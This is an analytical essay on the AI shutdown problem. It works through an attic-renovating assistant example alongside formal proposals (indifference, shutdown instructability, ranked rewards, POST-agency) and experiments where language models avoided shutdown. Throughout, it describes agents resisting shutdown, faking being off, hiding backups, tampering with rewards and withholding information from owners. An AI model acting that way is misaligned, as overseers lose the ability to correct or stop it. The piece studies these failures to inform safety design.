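Suppose an assistant thinks its owner wants her attic turned into a gym, a library or a guest room. It starts on the gym and she reaches for the off switch, so it rules out the gym and gives the other two rooms 50% each. The numbers are invented. The right room is worth 100 to her and the wrong one −30. A room that is half library and half guest room is worth 40, whichever she wants. If the assistant shuts down, she builds the right room herself but less well, which is worth 60. Shutting down has the highest expected value, so the assistant does so even though it is the better builder.

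Yudkowsky then adds a sixth option. The agent avoids the shutdown, gathers all the evidence it can, and acts on what it has learned. If finding out which room she wants takes time worth 5, the assistant's main options are

| What the assistant does | Value it expects |
|---|---|
| Picks one of the two rooms at random | 0.5 × 100 − 0.5 × 30 = 35 |
| Builds half of each | 40 |
| Shuts down and leaves the attic to her | 60 |
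| Avoids the shutdown, learns, then builds | 100 − 5 = 95 |

The assistant now resists, and it would do so even if its learning were somewhat unreliable. If it expected to identify the right room with probability q, the last option would be worth 130q − 35, which is more than 60 when q is above about 73%.

Now suppose she wants none of these rooms and wants the attic left alone, because her mother's letters are in it. She reached for the switch because the assistant was about to empty the attic, but the assistant could interpret this only as evidence against the gym. It then notices that she reads a lot and never has visitors, and becomes nearly certain that she wants a library. Emptying the attic to build one is worth −50 to her, but the assistant still expects about 95. If she tells it to leave the boxes where they are, the order fits both hypotheses equally well, so it changes nothing.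 No observation lowers the assistant's estimate of how well the library will turn out.

If she does want a library, the assistant reasons and behaves exactly the same way, and she is 35 better off than if it had let her switch it off.

### Learning without deferring

A theorem that I. J. Good published in 1967 explains why the sixth option looks so attractive. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, uses it to examine the off-switch game. If E stands for the possible observations and a for the available actions, then

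Σ_E P(E) · max_a E[U(a) | E] ≥ max_a E[U(a)]

The left side is the value of looking before choosing, and the right side is the value of choosing now. Whatever the agent observes, it can still take the action it would have taken without looking, so it never expects to lose by looking first.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compared the incentive to wait for a human with this theorem, but Neth points out that deferring differs from learning because an agent that defers gives up the option of hearing "no" and going ahead anyway. In his example, an assistant, Rob, considers booking an expensive hotel for Alice and thinks its value to her is equally likely to be anything from −10 to 90. Booking without asking is worth 40. Letting her decide is worth 40.5 if her answer always reflects what she wants. If her answer misleads him with probability ε, letting her decide is worth 40.5 − 41ε, so Rob books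 without asking once ε is above about 1.2%. At 2%, letting her decide is worth 39.68, while hearing her answer and then choosing for himself is worth 40, because he would book the hotel whatever she said.

The agent with the sixth option also gets the information and still makes the decision itself. Good's theorem also assumes that learning affects only the agent's beliefs. Neth mentions the worry that an assistant might change Alice's preferences to make them easier to satisfy. An assistant that has avoided a shutdown in order to study its owner might find it quicker to persuade her to want a library than to learn what she wants.

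Neth doubts that real agents will meet the theorem's other conditions, which are that they maximise expected utility and are certain that they will update correctly. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, and an agent that gives some probability to updating wrongly can rationally refuse free information. This weakens both Yudkowsky's argument and the case for deference, but it is little help to the owner, because an agent that doesn't value learning has no reason to ask her anything.

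### Uncertainty that no observation can remove

Arbital explains that designers can't preserve deference by making the agent believe it can never find out which candidate is right, because that belief removes its reason to defer. The assistant values a shutdown at 60 only because the owner would then build the room she wants. If what she builds depends on what she wants, the assistant can learn which candidate is right by watching her. If she would build the same thing in either case, such as a half-and-half room worth 30, the assistant does better by building its own half-and-half room, worth 40, than by shutting down.

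This leaves a gap, because she might reveal her wishes only through what she does after the assistant shuts down. In that case, the assistant would gain by pretending to be off while watching her. Yudkowsky mentions a similar trick, in which an AI lets its original hardware shut down but keeps a hidden backup running.

Suppose instead that the remaining uncertainty has no connection with anything the agent could observe. The expected reward of an action a is then

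E[R(a)] = Σ_θ P(θ) · R_θ(a)

where the probabilities will never change again. The right side is itself a reward function, the average of the candidates weighted by their probabilities. An agent that is permanently 70% sure of a library and 30% sure of a guest room therefore ranks all actions exactly as if it were certain that the reward was 0.7 times the library reward plus 0.3 times the guest-room reward. Its doubt is real, but has no effect on what it does.

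The forum post *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain* argues that an agent acts cautiously because it expects to learn more about its goal, not simply because it is unsure of it, as people expect. The post measures this expected learning as the Kullback–Leibler divergence the agent expects between its beliefs in m steps' time and its present ones. This quantity can be zero even when the agent is as uncertain as possible between two rewards. The post adds that it shrinks to zero fairly fast when the agent follows its own policy.

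An agent may also stop looking before it has exhausted the evidence, once the next piece of information is worth less than the time and effort needed to get it. The attic assistant will never be completely sure about the library, and at some point it will judge that another week of watching isn't worth the delay.

### Acting now on what it will learn later

Yudkowsky's strongest claim is that, even before it finishes learning, a sufficiently capable agent will accept or resist correction just as if its designers had given it the final reward from the start. He reasons that if people can predict that the agent will eventually want to run things without interference, the agent can predict it too, and a Bayesian that knows what it will conclude already believes it.

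The table supports his claim for a permanent shutdown. The assistant prefers 95 to 60 before it has learned anything about libraries or guest rooms. Otherwise he overstates his case, because the assistant knows that it will settle on one of two rooms but doesn't know which. An assistant with the fixed goal of building a library would start emptying the attic today. The uncertain one first watches and asks questions, which gives its owner time to notice that it never mentions leaving the attic alone.

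How hard the assistant resists also depends on how much it would lose by being shut down. Suppose she wants to switch it off for a week and then let it continue unchanged, and it would lose 2 from the delay. It would resist only if it would lose less than 2 by resisting. Arbital allows for cases like this, in which an AI's goals differ from people's but it would lose more by fighting than it would gain by getting its way. The assistant has much more to lose if she plans to use the week to reprogram it.

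### Changing the prior

Once the owner understands the problem, she might ask the designers to add "leave the attic alone" to the assistant's list of hypotheses. The assistant judges this proposal by the hypotheses it has now. It might expect the longer list to make no difference, since it is certain that she wants one of the two rooms and thinks further evidence will confirm this. But it can also work out how an assistant with the new list would interpret everything she has already said and done. If that assistant would leave the attic untouched, the change is worth 0 under both of the present hypotheses, compared with 95 for carrying on unchanged. Being switched off is worth 60, so the assistant would rather let her switch it off than let her correct it.

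An agent with a fixed goal resists having that goal changed. The forum post *Am I understanding the problem of fully updated deference correctly?* describes the same problem one level up, where an agent that learns its goal protects the rule that tells it what to learn.

The post also distinguishes learning what people want from wanting to provide it. Learning is easier, and even an agent with bad goals would do it, since knowing what people want helps it deceive them. The harder step is writing the rule that picks out human values from everything else the agent knows about the world. Aliens would use the same Bayes' rule as we do but a different rule for what to value. Our rule might also require programmers to define in advance what counts as a human.

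Yudkowsky would like an agent to conclude, as people do when they reach for the switch, that its reasoning about the reward will be wrong even after it has taken their alarm into account. But an agent that accepts an observation as a sign of error will update on it and then trust the updated answer. He compares this problem to a puzzle called Death in Damascus, in which Death, an excellent predictor, tells a man that he will die in whichever of two cities he chooses. Whichever city he chooses, he then has reason to think he chose wrongly. Decision theories disagree about what he should do, and Arbital offers the puzzle only as a possible starting point for research.

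### If the prior is right

Supporters of value learning can accept most of this and deny that it is a problem. If the assistant is right that a shutdown would be bad for its owner, resisting it gives her more of what she wants. Similarly, parents serve a toddler best by staying when she is in a rage and wishes them gone. A commenter on *utility uncertainty vs expected information gain*, who has other worries about value learning, accepts that such a system would prevent people from shutting it down and calls it "aligned but not corrigible".

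On this view, Yudkowsky's example is a problem only because none of the agent's three candidates is the true utility function. No supporter of the approach would choose a prior that gives the true function a probability of zero. If one of the three were true, an agent that learned which one and acted on it would do what people want, better than they could themselves. A prior over all computable utility functions would include the true one if any program can express it, although nobody knows how to build an agent that reasons with such a prior. The supporter concludes that "fully updated deference" is a new name for two problems, a wrong prior and the practical difficulty of building agents that keep accurate beliefs.

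An agent with the right prior would also have a strong reason to learn thoroughly. If it expects to act for a billion years, it should be willing to study a single question about human values for a thousand years if the answer has more than about a one-in-a-million chance of doubling the value of everything that follows. It also doesn't need to get every detail right. For example, a household robot can clean a house acceptably without discovering the ideal schedule.

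Yudkowsky agrees about this case. He writes that if designers had a prior that reliably led to human values, they could tell the AI to improve itself as fast as it liked. He wants corrigibility for the case where they have tried to write such a prior and failed.

Greater capability corrects only what the agent treats as a question of fact, so a supporter cannot assume that a more capable agent will discover that resisting was a mistake. The attic assistant could learn every fact about the letters, including how its owner would feel about losing them, and still have no hypothesis under which her feelings count against a library.

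Designers who trust their prior could let the learner finish, then inspect what it has learned before giving it any power. This would probably work in the attic example, because someone reading the assistant's conclusions would see that they covered two rooms but left out the option of doing nothing. But it would be much harder to spot one missing consideration among thousands.

### The exchange between Yudkowsky and Russell

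The two sides argued directly in Scott Alexander's blog post *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (Astral Codex Ten, 2022). CHAI is the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, founded by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the papers on assistance games and the off-switch game. Alexander illustrates Yudkowsky's argument with an AI that wants to fill the universe with paperclips in people's favourite colour, which it guesses is blue. The people try to shut it down, arguing that otherwise it will never be sure of the colour. The AI asks them, learns that the answer is red, kills them and makes red paperclips.

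Russell replies that an AI could become certain of something so bad only if its designers had given it a prior that assigned zero probability to everything except people wanting paperclips in one of three colours. A sensible design would start with a weak prior and converge gradually, acting cautiously and asking permission in the meantime. Even if the prior excluded people's true utility function, it might include one that was 0.1% different, by which he means that an AI pursuing it would give people at least 99.9% of the utility they could have had, probably far more than they would achieve unaided.

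Alexander also discusses a utility function that differs from the true one by 0.1%, and thinks Yudkowsky's argument applies to it too. But he means a small difference in the function, whereas Russell means a small loss in the outcome. Skalse and Abate showed that, for reward functions, a small difference can still lead to a large loss. If designers could ensure that the loss was small, the owner would have little reason to want the off switch.

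Yudkowsky doubts that they could. He expects that under any learning rule people can now state, the agent will stop learning while its average reward is still so far from human values that maximising it would destroy everything people care about. In the exchange, neither he nor Russell gives evidence for his estimate of the likely error. Alexander declines to judge between them, and says they disagree about whether an AI could end up with a wrong model of human values that can't be corrected.

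Russell's second answer doesn't depend on how large the error is. He treats "do nothing, keep observing" as another proposed action in the off-switch game. The agent will announce this action and let people veto it, unless the agent is already certain what they will decide. He asks what the issue is if continuing to observe really is guaranteed to be harmless.

The attic numbers make it possible to test this. By the assistant's estimate, staying on to learn is worth 35 more than a shutdown. Suppose it also sees a small probability p that staying on is dangerous, for instance because its motor is overheating, in which case staying on is worth 100 less than a shutdown. If its owner never errs, any p above zero gives it a reason to let her decide. If she errs 5% of the time, it lets her decide only if

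0.95 × 100 × p > 0.05 × 35 × (1 − p)

which means that p has to be above about 1.8%. Russell is therefore right about an agent that sees a real risk in staying on and trusts its owner's judgment. But the letters are in no danger while the assistant is only observing. They are in danger when it starts to build, and by then it is sure about the library and sees no possible harm for her to prevent.

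They also disagreed about whether learning values is an advance on writing them down. Alexander had suggested that it only moves the difficulty up a level, because someone still has to get the rules for learning right the first time. Russell compares it to calculating the square root of an enormous number, where writing an algorithm and proving it correct is real progress over guessing the digits. Yudkowsky concedes that a correct rule for learning human values is almost certainly much simpler than the values themselves, but he objects that a wrong rule won't make the agent accept a shutdown just because the rule refers to humans.

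A more modest defence of value learning doesn't require a perfect prior. Full updating may be a long way off, and researchers may improve their models of human choice about as fast as AI systems become more capable. An agent acting on the best available prior could then be safe enough for the tasks people give it, at least for a time. This defence works only if people regularly replace the prior and agents either allow the replacement or are too weak to prevent it.

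### Recent arguments

*Will an AI with Private Information Allow Itself to Be Switched Off?* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, including Russell, 2024) presents the partially observable off-switch game. In that game, it is optimal for the agent never to wait for the human when she knows nothing useful that it doesn't. A fully updated agent believes it is in this position. If its prior is wrong, the belief is false, but the agent will act the same way.

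Neth doubts that designers can escape the problem by taking more care over the prior. A robot that always deferred wouldn't need a correct reward function, but one that allows for misleading answers defers only under some priors. Neth presumes that the correct prior is as hard to specify as the correct reward, whereas Yudkowsky thinks the learning rule is probably simpler. Neth worries more about irreversible actions than about mistakes such as booking an inconvenient hotel. In an example he borrows from Russell, an AI stops climate change by a method that turns the sky permanently orange, without asking first because it is confident that people will approve.

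In *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) thinks the burden of proof lies with those who predict that an agent won't comply with a shutdown request. He considers only shutdowns meant to prevent an existential catastrophe. He thinks such a request is a credible sign that carrying on could be disastrous, particularly if people can express how worried they are. An agent that takes the request seriously will become more confident that disaster is possible and will usually comply. To predict otherwise, one has to assume that the agent is badly confused about human preferences or largely indifferent to them, even after people have stated them emphatically. He compares the agent to his dog, which often does things he doesn't want but will not eat him, and which drops food it finds on a walk when told to, though it would prefer to eat it.

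Whether an emphatic order is enough to stop the agent depends on which possibilities its prior allows. Suppose the attic assistant has almost finished learning. It is 99% sure that she wants a library, which would be worth 100, and gives a 1% chance that she wants the attic left alone, in which case the library would be worth −50. A shutdown is still worth 60. The assistant prefers a shutdown once it thinks the chance that she wants the attic left alone is above about 27%, so an order will stop it if she is more than 36 times as likely to give that order when she wants the attic left alone as when she wants a library. A casual "stop" might not be enough, but shouting and standing in front of the boxes probably would be, because she would hardly ever do that if she wanted a library.

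If the assistant's prior gives that wish a probability of zero, shouting "stop" has no more effect than saying it casually. Thorstad is right that the claim that an agent would be this confused needs an argument, and that the difficulty of building a perfectly aligned agent isn't one. An agent would also have to be wrong about something very obvious to misunderstand people who are begging it not to kill them. The attic assistant is wrong about something much less obvious. It has understood almost everything about its owner, and no order she could give would tell it about the letters.

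## Shutdown that does not depend on the learned reward

If the designers had built the attic assistant to obey a stop order regardless of what it believed about its owner's wishes, the order could still stop it without teaching it anything about the letters. Carey's override was such a design, and it worked until the assistant found the back stairs. Other proposals try to do better by allowing for errors in the reward function, the prior and the model of the human, but each needs something else to be right.

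The same case can test all of them. The assistant is certain that clearing the attic is worth 10 to its owner, so no evidence can change its mind. Clearing the attic is actually worth −20, because the boxes hold her mother's letters, and a shutdown is worth 0. She orders the assistant to shut down.

### Indifference to the order

Utility indifference, which Soares and colleagues analysed in 2015, gives the agent two reward functions. The normal one, R_N, applies as long as nobody orders a shutdown. The other, R_S, applies after an order and depends only on whether the agent is off, so designers can write it without knowing what the owner wants. Carey and Everitt set R_S at 0 if the agent is off and −k if it is still running. An order also brings a compensation payment:

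f = E[R_N | no order] − E[R_S | order]

If p is the probability of an order, the agent expects a total of

(1 − p) · E[R_N | no order] + p · (E[R_S | order] + f) = E[R_N | no order]

Since p drops out, the agent gains nothing by making an order more or less likely.

In the test case, the assistant expects 10 if no order comes, so f is 10. Once she gives the order, switching off earns it 0 + 10 = 10, while carrying on, with k = 100, earns it −100 + 10 = −90. It therefore shuts down while still certain that clearing the attic was a good idea.

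The right-hand side covers only the cases in which no order comes, so such an agent doesn't prepare for one. If the battery in the receiver for her orders runs down, the assistant has no reason to replace it. Soares and colleagues also found that such an agent may build other agents that ignore shutdown commands.

Causal indifference, which Jessica Taylor proposed in 2016, corrects this. The agent maximises

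E[R_N | do(no order)] + E[R_S | do(order)]

where "do" means that the agent imagines the order being given or withheld regardless of its own actions. In Carey's game with the back stairs, the faulty assistant expected 28 from going through the hall and 28.01 from the stairs, where nobody could stop it. With k = 100, the hall now scores 28 + 0 = 28 and the stairs 28.01 − 100 = −71.99. The assistant goes through the hall, and it would replace the battery too.

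But the assistant still has no reason to keep her informed. If covering the boxes with a sheet makes them easier to carry, the assistant will do so, and she may never find out that there is something to stop.

### Shutdown instructability

Carey and Everitt built that missing piece into a definition. They call an agent shutdown instructable if it meets three conditions:

1. Obedience: if the human orders a shutdown, the agent and any agents it has built shut down with certainty.
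2. Vigilance: the agent ensures that she orders a shutdown whenever, on the information she has, stopping would be better for her than letting it continue.
3. Caution: her expected utility if the agent shuts down is never below zero, where zero is a neutral outcome.

Without the third condition, an assistant could satisfy the first two by making itself indispensable. For example, it might remove a roof beam and hold up the roof itself, so that switching it off would bring the roof down. The human would then be right not to order a shutdown.

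An agent that meets all three conditions benefits her on average, because she orders a shutdown whenever continuing would be worse than stopping, and the agent obeys. Her expected utility is therefore at least what she would get if the agent always shut down, and caution ensures that this amount is zero or more.

This guarantee doesn't require the agent to know what the human wants. Carey and Everitt contrast it with shutdown alignment, in which an agent shuts down when it should, whether or not the human orders it to. In their example, a chatbot manipulates its user and then does the opposite of what he says, but it has worked out whether he enjoys the conversation and stops at the right times. It serves him well until his values change and he only wants the chatbot to obey him.

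They prove that obedience and vigilance together are equivalent to a stronger property: the human does at least as well as she would with an immediate shutdown, even under any change in her values that leaves her vigilant. The theorem covers values that the agent can't represent, such as a fondness for old letters.

None of the earlier algorithms that Carey and Everitt examined meets the three conditions without strong assumptions. Utility indifference gives only a weaker version, in which the agent obeys the orders that actually occur. Causal indifference can give the full version, but only if an agent that doesn't care about the order also happens to leave the human vigilant. An agent in an assistance game shuts down at the right times if it knows the human's values and other conditions hold, so this result doesn't help when its reward function is wrong.

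The paper's own algorithm maximises any reward function, true or false, subject to the three conditions. But vigilance and caution both refer to the human's true utility, and the paper concedes that designers who knew that utility could simply build an agent to maximise it.

If the attic assistant used its own reward instead of her utility, the error would return and affect everything except obedience. The assistant would believe that carrying on was worth 10 and that she therefore had no reason to order a shutdown, so it would count her as vigilant even if she had no idea what was in the boxes. It would also see no harm in stopping with the letters out in the rain.

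Carey and Everitt suggest approximations that require less knowledge of the human's values. Designers could train the agent to explain the consequences of its plans, have AI advisers debate those plans, or penalise actions with large or irreversible effects. Carey and Everitt expect some of these to be inadequate, because vigilance has to hold with certainty.

Obedience needs its own definition of "shut down", which becomes harder to write as systems become more capable. Cutting the power to a system that runs an electricity network may be dangerous, and it achieves little if the system has already handed its work to other agents.

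### Five rewards in strict order

*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, by Aran Nayebi, begins with an impossibility result. It considers planning problems that contain three things:

- an action that shuts the agent down and earns 0 from then on
- an action that replaces all later rewards with a constant more than twice the largest genuine one
- catastrophic states that people want to avoid but that earn the agent a positive reward

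According to Nayebi's proposition, no agent that maximises the discounted sum of a single reward can meet all five of Soares and colleagues' conditions across this class of problems.

The proof compares the total discounted reward from each action. If genuine rewards are at most 10 a step and the agent values each step at nine-tenths of the one before, it can earn at most 10/(1 − 0.9) = 100 without tampering. Tampering with its reward to receive 21 a step earns 210, and shutting down earns 0. The agent therefore resists shutdown whenever it can earn anything by staying on, and tampers with its reward whenever it can. The proof then adds a valuable resource that the agent can reach only through a catastrophic state, so the agent enters that state to get it.

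The proposition depends heavily on its assumptions, which fix the reward for being off at 0 whether or not anyone has ordered a shutdown. This excludes the payment used in utility indifference, so the proposition rules out one kind of reward function rather than single rewards in general.

Nayebi proposes giving the agent five ranked rewards, weighted so heavily towards the first that no gain in a lower-ranked reward can justify a serious loss in a higher-ranked one. The weights here are invented, but they meet the paper's conditions if every breach of caution scores −1.

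| Reward | What it measures | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off | 60 |
| Switch access | 0 if the off switch remains as likely to work as before, down to −1 if not | 40 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if everything the agent says is true, otherwise −1 | 30 |
| Caution | 0 if a set of other goals remains as achievable as before, down to −1 if not | 25 |
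| Task | the agent's ordinary reward, here between −10 and 10 | 1 |

The attic assistant scores at most −60 + 30 + 10 = −20 if it clears the attic without asking, and at least 60 − 30 − 25 − 10 = −5 if it waits for approval. So it waits, even though it is certain that the job is worth 10. She refuses, and it is switched off under the rules of the game.

The five rewards add up to one number, so the agent still has a single reward. The impossibility result does not apply to it because it is rewarded for waiting, unlike the agents in that result. The proofs also assume that no reward exceeds a fixed limit, which excludes the tampering action. Nayebi proposes hard-wiring the five rewards, and a version from February 2026 adds a penalty for any change to them.

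The design also depends on the overseer. Nayebi gives an example in which the overseer approves everything, the action is worth −2, and a shutdown is worth −1. The agent is fully corrigible, but the overseer gets −2 every time.

### If a high-ranked reward is wrong

Designers may have to train some of these five rewards from examples, and the paper proves that small errors do limited damage. The probability that the agent acts without approval, lies or breaches caution is at most

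C · (planning error + 4 · reward error)

where C depends on the gaps between the weights and is 1/3 for the weights above. If the agent plans perfectly and its total reward is never wrong by more than 0.01, the probability is at most about 1.3%.

The abstract describes the reward error as a mean squared error, but the theorem assumes a limit on the error in every possible history, so a large error in one history can make its bound useless. For example, an assistant might learn from its examples that pausing for ten seconds counts as waiting for approval. When it pauses and then clears the attic, it gives itself +1 for deference instead of −1, so its total is off by 2 × 60 = 120. The bound on the probability becomes 4 × 120/3 = 160, which rules nothing out because a probability is never more than 1.

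If only one history in a million were like this, the mean squared error would be about 0.014. But an agent that maximises the learned reward will look for such histories, because pausing earns the full reward for deference without the risk of a refusal. The lower rewards cannot correct the mistake either, because the weights are chosen to keep them from outweighing the higher ones.

Over many rounds, the theorem also requires an agent that places little value on future rounds. According to the appendix, larger weights can't satisfy the theorem's conditions if γ, the value of the next round relative to this one, is 1/2 or more. It suggests limiting the size of the rewards. Together, the conditions require γ to be below 1/9. The margin protecting caution must exceed 2γ/(1 − γ) times the sum of the weights, but it is at most w, the weight on caution. The four safety weights are each at least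 w, so they sum to at least 4w, and 8γ/(1 − γ) must be less than 1.

Nayebi concludes that the remaining problem is the ordinary machine-learning one of collecting enough of the right data. That is partly fair, because an assistant can learn what waiting for approval means without learning anything about letters. But the training examples for deference can also be incomplete, and the assistant will trust what it learned from them just as firmly.

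### No preference about when to stop

*Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency* (Thornley, 2025) proposes that agents should have no preference about how long they run. POST stands for "Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories", where a trajectory is one possible run of the agent, ending in shutdown. The agent can prefer one eight-hour trajectory to another, but it has no preference between an eight-hour trajectory and a four-hour one. "Preference" here describes behaviour, so an agent prefers an option if it always picks it, and has no preference if it picks at random.

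Ordinary indifference is not enough, because if an agent values a short run and a long run exactly equally, any improvement to the long one makes the agent prefer it, and it may then resist shutdown. Thornley uses ice cream to illustrate a lack of preference that survives such improvements. Someone may have no preference between pistachio and mint, and still have none after the shop adds chocolate chips to the mint, even though she prefers mint with chips to plain mint. Similarly, under POST, no improvement, however large, creates a preference between runs of different lengths.

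Together with some other conditions, this implies a rule that Thornley calls Neutrality+. If two plans could lead to the same set of run lengths, the agent adds up the value it expects at each length and ignores how likely each length is. The attic assistant might face this choice:

| Plan | Value if shut down at noon | Value if shut down in the evening | Chance of a noon shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|
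| Start clearing | 4 | 10 | 90% |
| Jam the off switch, then clear | 3 | 9 | 10% |

An ordinary agent expects 0.9 × 4 + 0.1 × 10 = 4.6 from the first plan and 0.1 × 3 + 0.9 × 9 = 8.4 from the second, so it jams the switch. A neutral agent compares 4 + 10 = 14 with 3 + 9 = 12, so it starts clearing. All these values come from the assistant's false reward, but the neutral agent still leaves the switch alone because jamming takes time from the job no matter when the day ends. Thornley argues that, for this reason, even an agent that cared only about making paperclips would allow shutdown.

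If jamming took no time, both plans would add up to 14 and the assistant would have no reason to leave the switch alone. The approach also needs a switch that works without the assistant's help. If she only tells the assistant to shut down and relies on it to do so, obeying and ignoring her lead to runs of different lengths, and by Thornley's definition the assistant chooses between such runs at random.

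Designers can train this behaviour, at least in small agents. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, used grids in which an agent collects coins before a shutdown that it can delay by pressing a button. In one grid, it can reach a coin worth 2 in the normal time, or press the button and reach a coin worth 4. The agent plays the same grid repeatedly, and the reward for a coin worth c is

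λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) · c/m

where i is the number of the current round, a is how often the agent has already chosen this run length, k is the number of lengths available and m is the most it could collect in a run of this length. Dividing by m makes the small coin in the short run count as much as the large coin in the long one. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, an agent that repeats its first choice in the second round gets 0.95, and one that switches gets 1.05. Because it can't remember what it chose before, the best it can do is choose at random.

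The researchers tested two kinds of agent on 200 grids not used in training. The agents scored 0.75 and 0.77 on neutrality, which is 1 when an agent picks both lengths equally often. An agent that chose one length about 79% of the time would score 0.75. A language model choosing among written descriptions of such grids scored 0.96. The grid agents also collected 11% and 18% more of the coins available at their chosen length than agents with an ordinary reward, perhaps because choosing at random kept them from overfitting to the training grids.

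Thorstad objects that this measure ignores what the agents give up. In the grid with two coins, an agent that always presses the button collects 4, while a neutral one averages 3. If the larger coin were worth 1,000, the neutral agent would still leave it behind half the time and average 501. The loss has no upper limit, yet the neutral agent gets the maximum usefulness score in both cases. Cullen and colleagues acknowledge that the number of coins collected would better match the everyday meaning of "useful". They chose their measure instead because an agent that always pressed the button would prefer longer runs, and might therefore resist shutdown.

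The objection matters most when the owner wants a longer run. An assistant that strictly follows Neutrality+ wouldn't spend a minute checking a loose stair if a fall would only end its run early.

### The same order under each design

The designs differ more in what happens before the shutdown order than after it. The table compares an owner who has seen the letters and orders a shutdown with an owner who doesn't know the letters are in the boxes. In both cases, the assistant is certain that its false reward is correct.

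| Design | She orders a shutdown | She doesn't know about the letters | What the design gives up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Stops, if it can still receive the order and hasn't taken a route where nobody can stop it | Clears the attic | Planning for interruptions, however likely |
| Causal indifference | Stops | Clears the attic | Any faster method that she couldn't interrupt |
| Carey and Everitt's three conditions | Stops | Makes sure she knows enough to decide, but only if it can measure her true utility | Work without constant supervision |
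| Five ranked rewards | Waits for her answer and stops | Asks, but she may approve | Any action without approval |
| Equal-length preferences | Lets her use a working switch, but may ignore a spoken order | Clears the attic | The benefits of running longer |

Every design can stop the assistant despite its false belief, but most save the letters only if she already knows about them. The ranked rewards forbid lies, but as Nayebi notes, a true statement can still leave out something important. For example, the assistant could ask, "May I take these boxes of paper to the skip?" without lying or mentioning the letters.

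### Tests on language models

Recent experiments show that the wording of an instruction can greatly affect whether a language model avoids shutdown. Thorstad reviews one in which Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues gave thirteen models a list of maths problems and warned them partway through that asking for the next problem would shut them down. OpenAI's o3 and GPT-5 and xAI's Grok 4 avoided the shutdown in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to comply with shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Grok 4's rate fell to 2% when the instruction gave shutdown priority over every other instruction.

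Researchers at Google DeepMind then found that three leading models stopped resisting altogether once the instructions explained how to comply. Thorstad concludes that the original results are weak evidence about cases where people make both the order and its reason clear. The models date from 2025, and newer ones have replaced them. The experiments varied only the prompts, so they don't test any of the designs above.

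*ShutdownMod* (2026) offers a more general test, which inserts a shutdown request at a chosen point in a recorded conversation. The agent can stop, postpone the shutdown, refuse it or ask for the request's digital signature to be checked. The signature shows whether the request comes from the trusted operator, so an agent could refuse an impostor's request without judging whether the order was wise.

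### Obedience or good judgment

Defenders of value learning can object that making shutdown independent of the learned reward gives up too much. Milli and colleagues showed that a robot with a correct model does better if it sometimes disobeys, and defenders can argue that an agent whose uncertainty matches its real chance of error would defer when it should. Carey and Everitt accept that people sometimes make harmful requests, and that designers then have to limit those people's control.

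How the two compare depends on how often the agent is certain and wrong. Take an owner who mistakenly stops 5% of good jobs, each worth 10, and correctly stops every harmful one, each worth −20. An assistant that always obeys loses an average of 0.5 on each good job. An assistant that trusts its own judgment loses nothing on those, but it loses 20 on every harmful job that it is certain is good. If such jobs are a fraction f of the total and the rest are good, obedience is better when

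20f > 0.5 · (1 − f)

which means that f is above about 2.4%. If the letters were worth −200, the threshold would be about 0.25%.

An agent with well-calibrated uncertainty would account for f on its own. The attic assistant can't, because it estimates f as zero. Its designers have to estimate f for it, and unless they can show that f is below the threshold, she is better off with an assistant that always stops.

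Designers can use different approaches for different decisions. An assistant could use its uncertain estimate of her wishes to decide which boxes to bring down first, and still treat "stop" as an order that needs no interpretation. Thornley similarly presents his own proposal as a third line of defence, in case designers fail both to make agents do what people want and to make them reliably averse to resisting shutdown.
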